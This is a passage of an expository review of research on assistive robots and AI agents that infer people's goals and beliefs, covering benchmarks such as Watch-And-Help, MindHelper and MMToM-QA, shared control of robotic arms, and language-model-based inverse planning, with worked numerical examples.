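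| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated player | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant, and with an expert human player. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

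The assistant's response to corrections impressed participants. If it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others itself. A wrong guess can therefore replace a question when the mistake is easy to correct. Guessing is reasonable in Minecraft, where removing a block takes one action. A robot that cracks eggs for an omelette nobody wanted can also learn from the person's response, but it can't undo the mistake.

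Imitation might still produce good assistants, despite the gap between 3.1 and 1.7. The imitation-trained assistant had practised predicting a simulated player over 10,000 games, but it had only nine recorded sessions of a human expert assisting somebody. Many more recordings might have improved it a lot.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Watch-And-Help, set in the VirtualHome simulator, is a widely used test for household tasks. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes its two stages. First, an assistant called Bob watches Alice carry out a task once and infers her goal. He then helps her reach the same goal as quickly as possible in a home he hasn't seen before. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review of research on robots and mental states, presents the test as important because the assistant has to prove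 its understanding by cooperating.

But Bob has seen the whole task before he has to do anything, and people don't usually demonstrate a task before a robot helps them with it. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) therefore removes the demonstration in a version called Online Watch-And-Help, where the helper has to infer the goal while the person is working. The tasks include setting a table, loading a dishwasher and stocking a fridge, with 661 possible goals altogether. The helper may be unsure which objects the person wants, how many, or where they should go.

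The program NOPA starts with a neural network that compares the home's initial state with its current state and proposes 20 goals. For each goal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps. If the person does something that isn't in the predicted plan, NOPA discards that goal. Once it has discarded all 20, or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 more. Using the network to propose goals makes the search fast. Sequential Inverse Plan Search keeps goals that don't fit the person's behaviour but gives them less weight.

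NOPA then chooses how to help by looking for results that would be useful under many of the remaining guesses. It values each possible result $e$, such as "the person is holding a plate", as

$$V(e) = w_r\, p(e)\, \max\big(L_M(e) - L_H(e),\, 0\big) - w_c\, L_H(e) - w_m\, \Delta(e)$$

Here $p(e)$ is the share of guesses that include the result, and $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the numbers of steps the person and the helper would need to achieve it. $\Delta(e)$ measures how much further the result would take the home from its initial state, and is included so that the helper avoids making a mess. The weights $w$ set how much each part counts.

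Suppose the person has picked up two forks. Of the 20 guesses, 18 include plates, but nine of those put them on the kitchen table and nine on the coffee table. Let $w_r$ and $w_c$ be 1, as in the team's tests, and leave out the last term. With invented step counts, the options compare as follows:

| Possible help | Share of guesses | Steps for the person | Steps for the helper | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
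| Hand the person a plate | 0.90 | 30 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Put a plate on the kitchen table | 0.45 | 40 | 14 | −2.3 |

The helper hands over the plate after doing most of the carrying, and the person decides where the plate goes without having to answer a question. A helper that acted on the most likely goal would have to pick a table and would be wrong half the time.

In one simulated test, a person was setting the kitchen table for three. After the person took two steps towards the dishwasher, NOPA had ruled out goals that involved apples or salmon, which were elsewhere, but it did not yet act. At step 8 the person took a fork, and at step 9 NOPA set off to fetch a plate. It identified the table only at step 10, when the person walked towards it. If NOPA later finds that it has picked up too many forks, it returns the extra one.

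A helper that knew the goal from the start reached a speed-up of 129%. Among the helpers that had to infer the goal, NOPA gave the largest speed-up. Without inverse planning, NOPA took much longer to identify the goal, which reduced its speed-up significantly. Helpers that acted only on the most likely goal also did worse than NOPA, particularly when their network was trained on 300 recorded tasks instead of 6,000.

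Ten people who had never used the system then controlled the main character over 40 trials, working alone or with one of three helpers. NOPA again gave the largest speed-up, followed by the helper that acted on the most likely goal and then the one that picked a goal at random. NOPA's speed-up with people did not differ significantly from its speed-up with the simulated partner. This is reassuring because the simulated partner used the same planner that NOPA used to interpret its actions, but with ten tasks, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. The helper could also always see the complete state of the home, including inside the cupboards.

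### Learning to do nothing

A helper in Online Watch-And-Help always works with someone who has a task it could speed up. At home, people spend much of the day doing things they need no help with, and a robot has to recognise those times too.

In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) began with the question of what help to give. They made 590 simulated scenes, 390 involving a false belief and 200 an unstated goal. In one scene, Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves, David moves it to the fridge, and Alice comes back and looks around. In another, someone puts a carrot on a cutting board and starts searching, presumably for a knife. Given a video of the scene, a model describes what is visible, what the people believe and want, and what the robot should do, ending with a sequence of actions such as walking to the fridge and opening it.

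Vision-language models did badly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced 2.9% of the actions in the reference answers, while nine trained people produced 26.3%. Even people scored low because the measure is strict. Somebody who calls out "It's in the fridge!" helps Alice but doesn't match a reference answer that involves opening the fridge. A model the team trained on other scenes from the same collection reached 15.4%, but part of that gain must come from learning the expected format. Some of the models without this training scored zero because they wrote commands, such as "scan", that the robot couldn't carry out.

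The models also tended to guess from the surroundings instead of from what people did. If somebody in a kitchen was looking for an object that another person had taken, a model might predict that the person looking was going to clean the kitchenware.

MindPower doesn't test whether a model can choose the right moment to act, because the model sees the whole scene before it answers. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, June 2026), also led by Ruoxuan Zhang, turns the scenes into a live test by connecting the robot to the simulator, so that it sees events as they unfold and can change them. At each moment the robot either acts or does nothing. It must not step in merely because someone has a false belief. If David thinks the apple is on the table but is busy with something else, the robot should stay silent, and it should fetch the apple only once his mistake stops him from finding it.

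This rule prevents needless interruptions, but it can delay help. In the earlier cupboard example, the person walked left to get a plate that was on the right, and the best time for the robot to speak was during the walk. Under MindHelper's rule, the robot would presumably wait until the person had opened the wrong cupboard.

The team's own system, MindClaw, keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. After every observation, a component called the Trigger chooses whether to update the table, reason about what somebody believes or wants, produce an action, or do nothing. It follows rules that a language model extracted from earlier successes and failures. When no rule clearly applies, a model makes the choice.

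| System | Intervened in time when help was needed | Stayed silent when it was not | Average of the two | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 67.81% | 14.36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 55.05% | 3.80% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 53.16% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 50.00% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives MindClaw's rate of timely intervention as 36.63%, but the table gives 35.71%, and only the table's figure is consistent with the reported average. No other model intervened in time in more than 12.05% of cases or completed more than 3.80% of tasks. OneThinker, a model for reasoning about video, took no action in any episode and still averaged 50%, as would any robot that never acts.

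The average can also hide how often a robot would intervene needlessly. If only 50 of 1,000 episodes called for help, then at the rates in the table MindClaw would intervene usefully about 18 times and needlessly about once. Qwen3-VL-30B would intervene usefully 6 times and needlessly 54 times. Suppose that every timely intervention brought the right help and that, as in the kitchen, a useful intervention saved 4 steps and a needless one lost 6. MindClaw would then save 66 steps, while GPT-5.4 would lose about 7 and Qwen3-VL-30B about 300, so both of the latter would do worse than a robot that never intervened.

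Keeping a record of beliefs seems to matter a great deal. Without its table, MindClaw completed none of the tasks. Without the rules it completed 3.06%, mainly because it often failed to record what a person believed and so had nothing to compare with the facts later. The Trigger worked about equally well with GPT-5.5 and with a much smaller model, which suggests that MindClaw's advantage comes more from its structure than from the language model inside it. The other models had to choose an action directly from each new observation, without these aids, so a version of GPT-5.4 with the same table would be a fairer comparison. Even the best system missed nearly two thirds of the occasions when somebody needed help.

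### Acting on a look or a posture

Some needs can't be inferred from a person's actions. Somebody asleep on the sofa isn't doing anything that inverse planning could interpret, but most people would see that a blanket might be welcome. In *AToM-Bot*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) built a robot that acts on such cues. It takes a single picture with its head camera, and the vision-language model GPT-4V describes the person's face, gaze, gestures and posture, along with the light and nearby objects. From this description, the model infers how the person probably feels, what they might need, and which task a one-armed robot could do to help. The robot then finds the object it needs and carries out the task.

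The team tried this in 16 situations, such as a person eating something spicy in the kitchen or sweating on an exercise bike. The physical robot completed 111 of 160 attempts, or 69.4%. Fifty-nine people looked at pictures of the situations, wrote down what they thought the person needed, and rated the robot's answers from 1 to 7. Their average ratings were 6.42 for identifying the need, 6.15 for the proposed solution and 6.17 for carrying it out.

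These ratings are less informative than they look. In two situations, the robot's answers were less than 30% similar to the needs people had written down themselves, yet people rated them 6.59 and 6.27. People seem to have approved of any need that sounded plausible. Each situation was also designed to contain a need, so the robot never had to recognise that somebody needed nothing.

Designers of a robot that acts on cues don't have to supply a list of goals or a model of how people pursue them, as they do for inverse planning. The robot can also respond to fatigue or discomfort, which the planning systems don't account for. But a single picture doesn't show what happened earlier. A person standing at an open cupboard looks the same whether they have just found the plate or discovered that it isn't there. The errors in MindPower, where models based their inferences on the room instead of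 the person's actions, suggest how a robot that relies on cues could go wrong. A robot could combine the two approaches, using cues to detect that someone may need something and inverse planning to work out what.

### Help that nobody asked for

Ding and colleagues' ratings came from people who looked at pictures of someone else. An onlooker may think a robot is being kind when it brings coffee to a tired office worker, but the worker may not want a robot watching for signs of tiredness. The people in the pictures might also have denied having a need that seemed obvious to everyone else.

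The Minecraft players' ratings are closer to evidence of how people receive unrequested help, because the players received it themselves. Their average rating of 3.1 out of 5 suggests that people can find such help moderately useful even when it contains mistakes. But the players knew they would be working with an assistant, had agreed to build a particular house, and had no personal stake in who placed the blocks. By contrast, someone who has recently lost strength in one arm may care very much about pouring their own tea.

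Designers can include this dislike in the calculation. Suppose unrequested help bothers the person as much as $k$ extra steps, even when the robot brings the right object. Helping without asking is then worth $10p - 6 - k$, while asking is still worth 3. If $k$ is half a step, the robot should help without asking only when the probability is above 0.95, instead of 0.9. If $k$ is one step or more, helping without asking is never better than asking, however certain the robot is about the goal. If a person minds unrequested help at least as much as a question, the robot can use a better estimate of what they want to choose what to offer, but it should still ask before bringing it.

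## Does goal inference help people who steer a robotic arm?

Someone who steers a robotic arm has chosen to use a robot, but may still care how much of the work it does. Under *shared control*, the person gives commands, and the robot infers a target from them and adds movements of its own.

People who steer a robotic arm need help because it can move in more ways than they can control at once. To hold a fork above a piece of food, the arm needs three coordinates for its hand's position and three angles for its direction. A two-way joystick controls two of these at a time, so the person has to keep pressing a button to change which two. Some people can't use a joystick at all. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) lists hands-free alternatives, including brain–computer interfaces, eye trackers and sip-and-puff devices, which respond to breath through a tube. An eye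 tracker follows movement in only two dimensions, but the arm moves in three.

Eating is one of the most important uses for an assistive arm. But people who have these arms generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort, according to interviews cited in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017). A robot that knew which piece of food the person wanted could do most of the steering. The robot can infer the target by applying inverse planning to the person's joystick commands, because each push is evidence of it, just as a step to the left was in the kitchen.

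### Mixing two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa described *policy blending* in 2013. The robot predicts the person's target, works out how it would move there itself, and mixes that command with the person's:

$$u_{\text{arm}} = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{person}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

The robot's share, α, rises with its confidence in the prediction. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, measure confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest targets. Below a gap of 0.3 the robot adds nothing. Its share then rises in a straight line to 0.7 at a gap of 0.9 and stays there, so the person always keeps some control. (The formula they print would let the share go above 0.7, which is presumably a misprint.)

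Suppose the robot estimates a probability of 0.8 that the person wants the mug and 0.2 that they want the plate. The gap is 0.6, so the robot's share of control is 0.35. If the person pushes forward at 10 centimetres a second and the robot would go left at the same speed, the hand moves forward at 6.5 centimetres a second and left at 3.5. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the gap would be only 0.2 and the person would get no help.

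Blending is simple and quick to compute, but it doesn't include a check that the blended command is a good movement. If the person steers around the left of a jar and the robot steers around the right, the blended command can hit the jar, although either command alone would have been safe. The robot also gives no help until it can tell the targets apart, and in a cluttered scene the hand may have almost arrived by then.

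### Helping before the target is known

Some movements are useful whatever the person wants. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) introduced a method that finds them. It treats the target as the hidden part of a POMDP and chooses the robot's movement $a$ to minimise the expected remaining cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g \mid \text{commands so far})\; Q_g(x, u, a)$$

Here $x$ is the position of the arm, $u$ is the person's current command, and $Q_g$ is the remaining cost if the target is $g$. CLIPS later used the same kind of average to decide which door to unlock.

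Solving this problem exactly is intractable, as it is for POMDPs in general. *Hindsight optimisation* instead assumes that the robot will learn the true target right after its next movement. The robot can then solve the problem for each target separately and average the results. This estimate is optimistic because the robot may remain uncertain for much longer.

Suppose there is a piece of food on the left of the plate and another on the right, and the fork is pointing sideways. Turning it to point down takes 10 seconds, and moving it over either piece takes 3. With invented but simple numbers, the robot's options for the next second are:

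| The robot's movement | Seconds left if the target is on the left | Seconds left if it is on the right | Average at equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Move left | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Turn the fork | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The robot turns the fork down even when both pieces of food are equally likely to be the one the person wants. A blending robot would do nothing, because its confidence gap would be zero. Once the fork points down, moving left leaves 2 seconds to go if the target is on the left and 4 if it is on the right, so the robot moves left as soon as the left target is the likelier one.

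Unlike the robot in an assistance game, a robot that expects to learn the target without acting to find out has no reason to ask about it or to try a movement just to see how the person responds. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable for steering because the person sends commands continuously. Like CLIPS, their method counts only the person's actions as evidence, not the robot's own.

### Faster, but with less control

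Javdani and colleagues compared the two methods in two studies. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used a pair of joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending and moved the joysticks less, but they felt more in control with blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation). This preference was not statistically significant with so few people, but the team had expected them to prefer hindsight optimisation. One participant became faster with practice but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

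Recordings of the commands suggest why people disagreed. Some who liked the constant help let the robot control most of the movement and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often steered against the robot, probably because it was taking a route they wouldn't have chosen.

The second study used a harder task that was closer to daily life. Twenty-three able-bodied people, aged 19 to 59, used a two-way joystick with three modes to position a fork over one of three pieces of food. They made five attempts with each of four methods: steering alone, blending, hindsight optimisation, and a fully autonomous robot that picked the food itself.

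With hindsight optimisation, people succeeded more often than with blending or when steering alone. They were also faster, switched modes less and moved the joystick less. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never switched modes. Blending was no faster than steering alone. On average, 29.4 seconds passed before its confidence was high enough for it to help, and it helped for only 31% of the time. By then people had usually done the hard part, turning the fork, themselves.

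This time people liked hindsight optimisation more than blending and ranked it higher, so they seem to accept a loss of control more readily when the task is difficult. They still felt less in control with each increase in the robot's role. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but on average people ranked it below steering without help. That difference was not significant. One participant complained that the autonomous robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". It took away the choice of food as well as the steering, so we can't tell which loss people minded. A fairer test would let them name the food first.

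People also corrected small errors in the robot's estimate of where the food was, which may be why hindsight optimisation succeeded slightly more often than full autonomy. But the method made these corrections difficult, because its list of targets contained the wrong position and it kept pulling the fork back there against the person's commands.

In 2012, Kim and colleagues studied the effect of autonomy on people with spinal cord injuries. Javdani and colleagues report that those participants preferred more control and that completion times were indistinguishable, so the result doesn't show whether they would have accepted a slower arm in exchange for more control. They might weigh control against speed and effort differently from the able-bodied volunteers. Someone who finds each button press exhausting may value the saved effort more, and someone who already depends on others for most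 things may value control more.

### Allowing for a change of mind

Javdani and colleagues assume that the person keeps the same target throughout. Jain and Argall allow it to change. At every moment, their program updates the probability $b_t(g)$ of each target:

$$b_t(g) \propto \prod_{i} P(\theta^i_t \mid g) \sum_{g'} P(g \mid g')\, b_{t-1}(g')$$

The sum moves some probability from each target to the others, in case the person has changed their mind. The team set the chance of a change at 0.1 per update. The product then multiplies the result by the likelihood of each observation $\theta^i_t$. The two observations are how close the hand is to the target and how well the joystick command agrees with the direction the robot would take. The program scores that agreement with the Boltzmann model.

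Suppose two movements to the left have raised the probability that the person wants the mug to 0.98, and the person now moves right, towards the plate. With the likelihoods from the kitchen example, a robot that assumes the goal never changes lowers that probability only to 0.88. A robot that allows for a change of mind lowers it to 0.51 and stops helping towards the mug. But it also gives old evidence less weight, so it loses confidence in a correct guess more quickly when the person's hand slips.

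Twelve able-bodied novices took part in the tests. They first watched a six-joint arm replay 30 recorded movements and guessed which of two to four objects it was heading for. The program that used both observations was right for more of the time than they were. The novices often said they weren't sure, perhaps because they preferred that to guessing wrong.

The novices then steered the arm themselves with a three-way joystick. They retrieved objects in three tasks and practised pouring and putting things down in a fourth. With help, they finished significantly faster and switched modes less. They were faster still when the program used the joystick direction as well as distance. However, everybody steered without help first, then with the distance-only program, then with the full one. Practice alone could have produced these improvements, so the study is better evidence of how accurate the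 predictions are than of how much time they save.

Jain and Argall tested a rule that measures confidence only by the distance to the nearest target, ignoring everything that happened earlier. The robot started helping significantly later with this rule than with the other three they tried. In the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues used the same kind of rule for blending, so some of the advantage of hindsight optimisation may have come from comparing it with a weak version of blending. Better inference would let a blending robot start sooner, though it still couldn't turn the fork while all the targets were equally likely.

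### When the operator misunderstands the machine

So far the robot has assumed that people know what their commands do. Suppose someone sits facing the arm, with a mug on their left and a plate on their right, and the joystick's "left" is the arm's left. The person wants the mug and pushes left, but the robot's hand moves towards the plate. A robot that assumes they understand the controls gives a probability of 0.88 that the plate is their goal and helps them reach it.

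Reddy, Dragan and Levine worked in 2018 on inferring an operator's mistaken beliefs about how a machine moves. The idea is to score each command by what the person expects it to do:

$$P(u \mid x, g, m) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(x, u; m)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the person's own model of the machine, and $Q_g$ is again a value, so higher is better. Although the command was a poor way to get the mug with this arm, it was a good choice for someone who thought "left" meant their own left.

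A robot can't tell from one push whether the person wants an unusual target or has a mistaken model of how the arm moves. If it assigns a 0.3 probability to the person confusing left and right, the probability that they want the mug is 0.35 after the push. Practice runs with a known target are more informative. If the robot asks the person to fetch the mug and they push the wrong way twice, the probability of confusion rises from 0.3 to 0.96. When they next push left with no stated target, the probability that they want the mug is 0.85. The robot could then make the movement the person expected. But most people would notice a reversed control within seconds, and a robot that kept correcting for it would be acting on a false belief about the person. Subtler errors, such as misjudging how far the arm drifts after a push, may last longer and be more worth correcting.

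### Changing what the operator sees

A robot can also leave the commands alone and correct the operator's view. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, describe an assistant that chooses what to show a person so that the person's beliefs come as close as possible to its own:

$$\tilde{o}_t = \arg\min_{o}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(b_{\text{assistant}} \,\|\, \hat{b}_{\text{person}}(o)\big)$$

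The function $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\hat{b}_{\text{person}}(o)$ is what the assistant predicts the person will believe after seeing $o$. To learn how someone perceives things, the assistant waits until they finish a task, asks what their goal was, and looks for the beliefs that would have made their actions sensible. The assistant doesn't need to know the goal of the current task, so it can help with goals that no designer listed.

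Twelve people tried this in four on-screen tasks, none involving a robotic arm. In a spacecraft-landing game, players reacted too late to small tilts. The assistant learned to exaggerate the tilt on the indicator, by a different amount for each player, and they kept the craft more level. In a driving game with a delayed picture, the assistant showed the car's predicted current position, and people stayed on the road much better. The driving result is more convincing because the team varied which version people played first. Everyone played the landing game without help first, although Reddy and colleagues point out that performance improved sharply when the help began.

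For a robotic arm, the same method might make the gripper look closer to a glass than it is, so that the person slows down in time. This would help only while the assistant was right about both the glass and the person. A carer who judges distances normally would look at the same screen and think the gripper was closer than it is.

### Steering a model that can already move

Policy blending and hindsight optimisation both need a list of targets and a way to reach each one. A vision-language-action model can supply the movements instead, and the person can state the goal in words. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds shared control on Physical Intelligence's π0.5 without further training. The model does the long reaches. The robot hands control to the person when the model is about to open or close the gripper and the wrist camera shows that contact is near. The person can also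 take over at any time.

While the person steers, the program combines the joystick command $u$ with the model's own plan:

$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\; p(a)$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to movements instead of goals. The model supplies the prior $p(a)$, the probability of each movement it might make. Suppose the model is equally likely to pass a cup on the left or the right, and the likelihood of the person's push is 0.9 for the left route and 0.1 for the right. The left route then gets a probability of 0.9. Policy blending would instead average the push with whichever route the model had picked, and the two could cancel out if that was the right route. On a test with a drawer and a toy grape, Song and colleagues' method produced significantly shorter paths than this kind of averaging.

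In the main study, 17 able-bodied novices saw a picture of a tidy table and had seven minutes to match it. They had to open a drawer, put objects into it and into a box, and stand a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups.

| Method | Share of the five subtasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 96.3% | 305.9 seconds |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 seconds |
| Model with spoken instructions only | 13.7% | Ran out of time |

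Assistron was slightly slower and less successful than the joystick, but people found it much less tiring, mentally and physically. They even rated it as quicker. With Assistron, they used the joystick for 41.7% of the time and spoke for another 14.8%, about 183 seconds in total. Assuming they steered throughout when they had only the joystick, Assistron reduced the time they spent directing the arm by about 40%. But they trusted Assistron less and were less inclined to agree that it did what they wanted.

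Song and colleagues also found that the people who were slowest with the joystick saved the most time with help, with a correlation of 0.76. Chance can produce the same pattern, because someone who has one bad run with the joystick will seem to improve a lot afterwards whether or not the help works. A real effect would be encouraging for people with motor impairments, whom the team plans to study.

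Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, let people steer an older model, π0-FAST, with six keys. The model generates its movement plan as a series of tokens, starting with the overall direction and ending with fine detail. A key press replaces the first few tokens, and the model fills in the rest. In a test with four blocks, replacing one token sent the arm to the intended block 38% of the time, while replacing two did so every time. Replacing more tokens made the path less direct, because the model generated less of it.

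Seven people then used this method. The robot put a toy banana in a drawer and closed the drawer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 10% when the model worked alone. When the task was to swap two sponges using a spare plate, people using the method completed 93.8% of the steps, compared with 16.7% for the model alone. The model has no memory, so it couldn't track where each sponge had started. These large gains show that people help the model. Chan and Kao didn't test whether the model helps people, which would require a comparison with plain manual control, as Song and colleagues did.

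### Reading the target from the brain

Brain implants have let people with paralysis reach and grasp with robotic arms. Usually the person has to produce every movement and correction through the implant, so errors in reading the signals build up during the movement. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reads only the target from the brain, and does so once. A trained network with cameras then controls the movement.

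The test used existing recordings from monkeys and a simulated arm. Each scene contained three cubes with nothing to indicate which one to pick up, so without the brain signal the network could do no better than one in three. Given only the decoded direction of the target, the network made the arm pick up the right cube in 69% of 132 new scenes. With a fuller summary of the brain activity, this rose to 81%. In one recording, signals from the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, gave 77%, compared with 53% for the primary motor cortex. The arm could also act on signals recorded before the monkey started to move.

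Electrodes on the scalp avoid surgery but give a weaker signal. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses them only for choosing an action. The person selects an object by looking at it, then imagines a movement to choose between options displayed over the scene, such as "Place" and "Use". Eighteen healthy people used the system for drinking, opening a drawer and operating an oven, and gave it a usability score above 70 out of 100, which counts as good. The robot has little to infer, since the person selects both the object and the action.

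Reading the target only once saves the person a lot of effort, but it removes the small corrections that the other methods use as evidence. The monkeys in the recordings never saw the simulated arm, so they couldn't correct it when it reached for the wrong cube. A person using such an arm would need a way to stop it, and the robot would need to treat being stopped as evidence that it had misread the target.

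## Can language models infer goals and beliefs fast enough to help?

Inverse planning can take too much computation for a robot that has to help in real time. SIMPLE, for example, tries millions of continuations for one short animation. A language model can read a description of a scene and name a likely goal almost immediately, but it may not have compared the alternatives properly or kept track of what the person has seen. If the robot acts on a wrong guess, it can be worse than having no helper, even if it responds quickly.

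*Amortised inference* means training a network in advance to output directly what explicit inference would compute slowly. Designers do most of the computation once, during training, so the robot has less to compute each time it infers a goal. For the narrow kitchen, they could simulate many people fetching mugs and plates, and train a network to output the probability of each goal from the person's steps. After the person takes one step to the left, a well-trained network would give the mug a probability of 0.88 without planning any routes.

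A network like this may be wrong in situations unlike its training data. Suppose none of the simulated kitchens had a wall that makes people who want the plate start left. In a kitchen with such a wall, the network might still output 0.88 when the right answer is 0.5. An inverse planner whose map showed the wall would output 0.5 the first time.

### A test with cupcakes and wine glasses

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models infer the goals and beliefs of people at home. It has 600 questions about 134 videos of simulated people looking for things in VirtualHome apartments. A typical video shows 36 actions. Half the questions are about beliefs and half are about goals, and each has two possible answers. A model gets a video clip and a written description of the apartment and the person's actions, and it often needs both to answer.

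In one clip, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table, opens and closes a cabinet, and walks on, perhaps towards the microwave. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. Emily probably wants the cupcake, because she could already have picked up the glass.

The table compares people with GPT-4V and with the team's own method, BIP-ALM.

| Type of question | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM |
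|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, when the person is right | 95.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| Belief, when the person is about to look in the wrong place | 96.7% | 13.0% | 68.0% |
| Goal, after the person opens a container and takes nothing | 83.3% | 4.0% | 72.0% |
| All 600 questions (120 for people) | 93.0% | 44.0% | 76.7% |

GPT-4V did worse than a coin toss overall because it made the same mistakes repeatedly. If someone looking for a cupcake was about to open a cabinet without one, GPT-4V usually answered that the person thought there was no cupcake inside. Jin and colleagues conclude that it confused the person's belief with the facts. A robot that did this could not warn someone heading for the wrong cabinet. When a person closed a container without taking anything, GPT-4V may have assumed that the person's goal was still inside. The kitchen robot that ignored beliefs made much the same mistake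 when it offered someone the mug they had just refused.

These scores are now history, but the team's method is still relevant. BIP-ALM stands for "Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models". It first turns the video and text into a list of facts and actions, and turns the two possible answers into hypotheses about the person's goal and belief. A language model then estimates how probable each observed action would be under each hypothesis, and the program combines the estimates:

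$$\frac{P(g_1, b_1 \mid s, a)}{P(g_2, b_2 \mid s, a)} = \frac{P(b_1^t \mid \hat{b}^{t-1}, s^t)}{P(b_2^t \mid \hat{b}^{t-1}, s^t)} \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a^\tau \mid g_1, b_1^\tau)}{\pi(a^\tau \mid g_2, b_2^\tau)}$$

Here $\pi(a^\tau \mid g, b^\tau)$ is the probability that someone with goal $g$ and belief $b^\tau$ takes action $a^\tau$. The first fraction compares how likely the person is to hold each belief now, given the estimate $\hat{b}^{t-1}$ of their belief a moment earlier.

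Suppose someone who wants the cupcake walks past the wine glass with probability 0.6 and opens the cabinet with probability 0.3. For someone who wants the glass, those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.2. If both goals were equally likely before these actions, the odds in this invented example are now 12 × 1.5, or 18 to 1, that the person wants the cupcake.

The language model replaces the planner, which is usually the slowest part, while Bayes' rule still compares the hypotheses. The model only has to evaluate one action at a time. This seems much easier than answering the whole question, because small language models with no special training did better inside this method than GPT-4 did alone. The version in the table used a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1,000 more simulated videos.

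Larger models judge actions better, but size alone doesn't help much. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), accuracy rose from 65.2% with 8 billion parameters to 69.4% with 405 billion when neither model had special training. The larger one only came close to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the simulated households. The team therefore used a small trained model to correct a large untrained one:

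$$\bar{\pi}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(a)\; \frac{\pi_{\text{small, trained}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{small, untrained}}(a)}$$

Suppose the large model assigns equal probability to a person opening the fridge and walking past it. Training has raised the small model's probability for opening the fridge from 0.3 to 0.6. The corrected probability of opening the fridge is then 0.78. Accuracy reached 81.3% with this method.

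### Hypotheses in ordinary words

BIP-ALM's designers chose in advance to model goals and beliefs, and each question supplied two hypotheses. An assistive robot at home would have to generate its own hypotheses.

ThoughtTracing, which Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) present in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, uses a language model to infer goals and beliefs. It works much like Sequential Inverse Plan Search, but each particle, or hypothesis, is a sentence, such as "David believes the stove might contain what he is looking for". The model writes four hypotheses and revises them after each event. It then rates how likely the person's latest action would be if each hypothesis were true, on a six-option scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program copies the better hypotheses and drops the worse ones. If they become too similar, it has the model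 rephrase them, although this doesn't correct a wrong hypothesis.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 200 text-only MMToM-QA questions, with the names of rooms and objects replaced by letters. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, and 64% when it also had the traced hypotheses. Two other models gained 11 to 12 percentage points. GPT-4o's gain is unclear because its printed scores conflict. The paper lists its scores without tracing as 82.3% on beliefs, 56.1% on goals and 56.0% on all questions, but the overall score can't be lower than both of the others. If the separate scores are right, tracing made almost no difference to GPT-4o's overall result. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 76.5% without tracing, higher than any model scored with it.

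*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also chooses which mental states to consider. In the paper's example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet for a customer. AutoToM must infer whether she believes the roses are fresh.

AutoToM starts with a very simple model that contains the true state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. A language model suggests possible values for the hidden variables and estimates the probabilities that connect them. Because AutoToM can't tell whether Kavya noticed the damage, it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. It then calculates how useful this model $M$ is for answering the question $q$:

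$$U(M, q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha\,|M|$$

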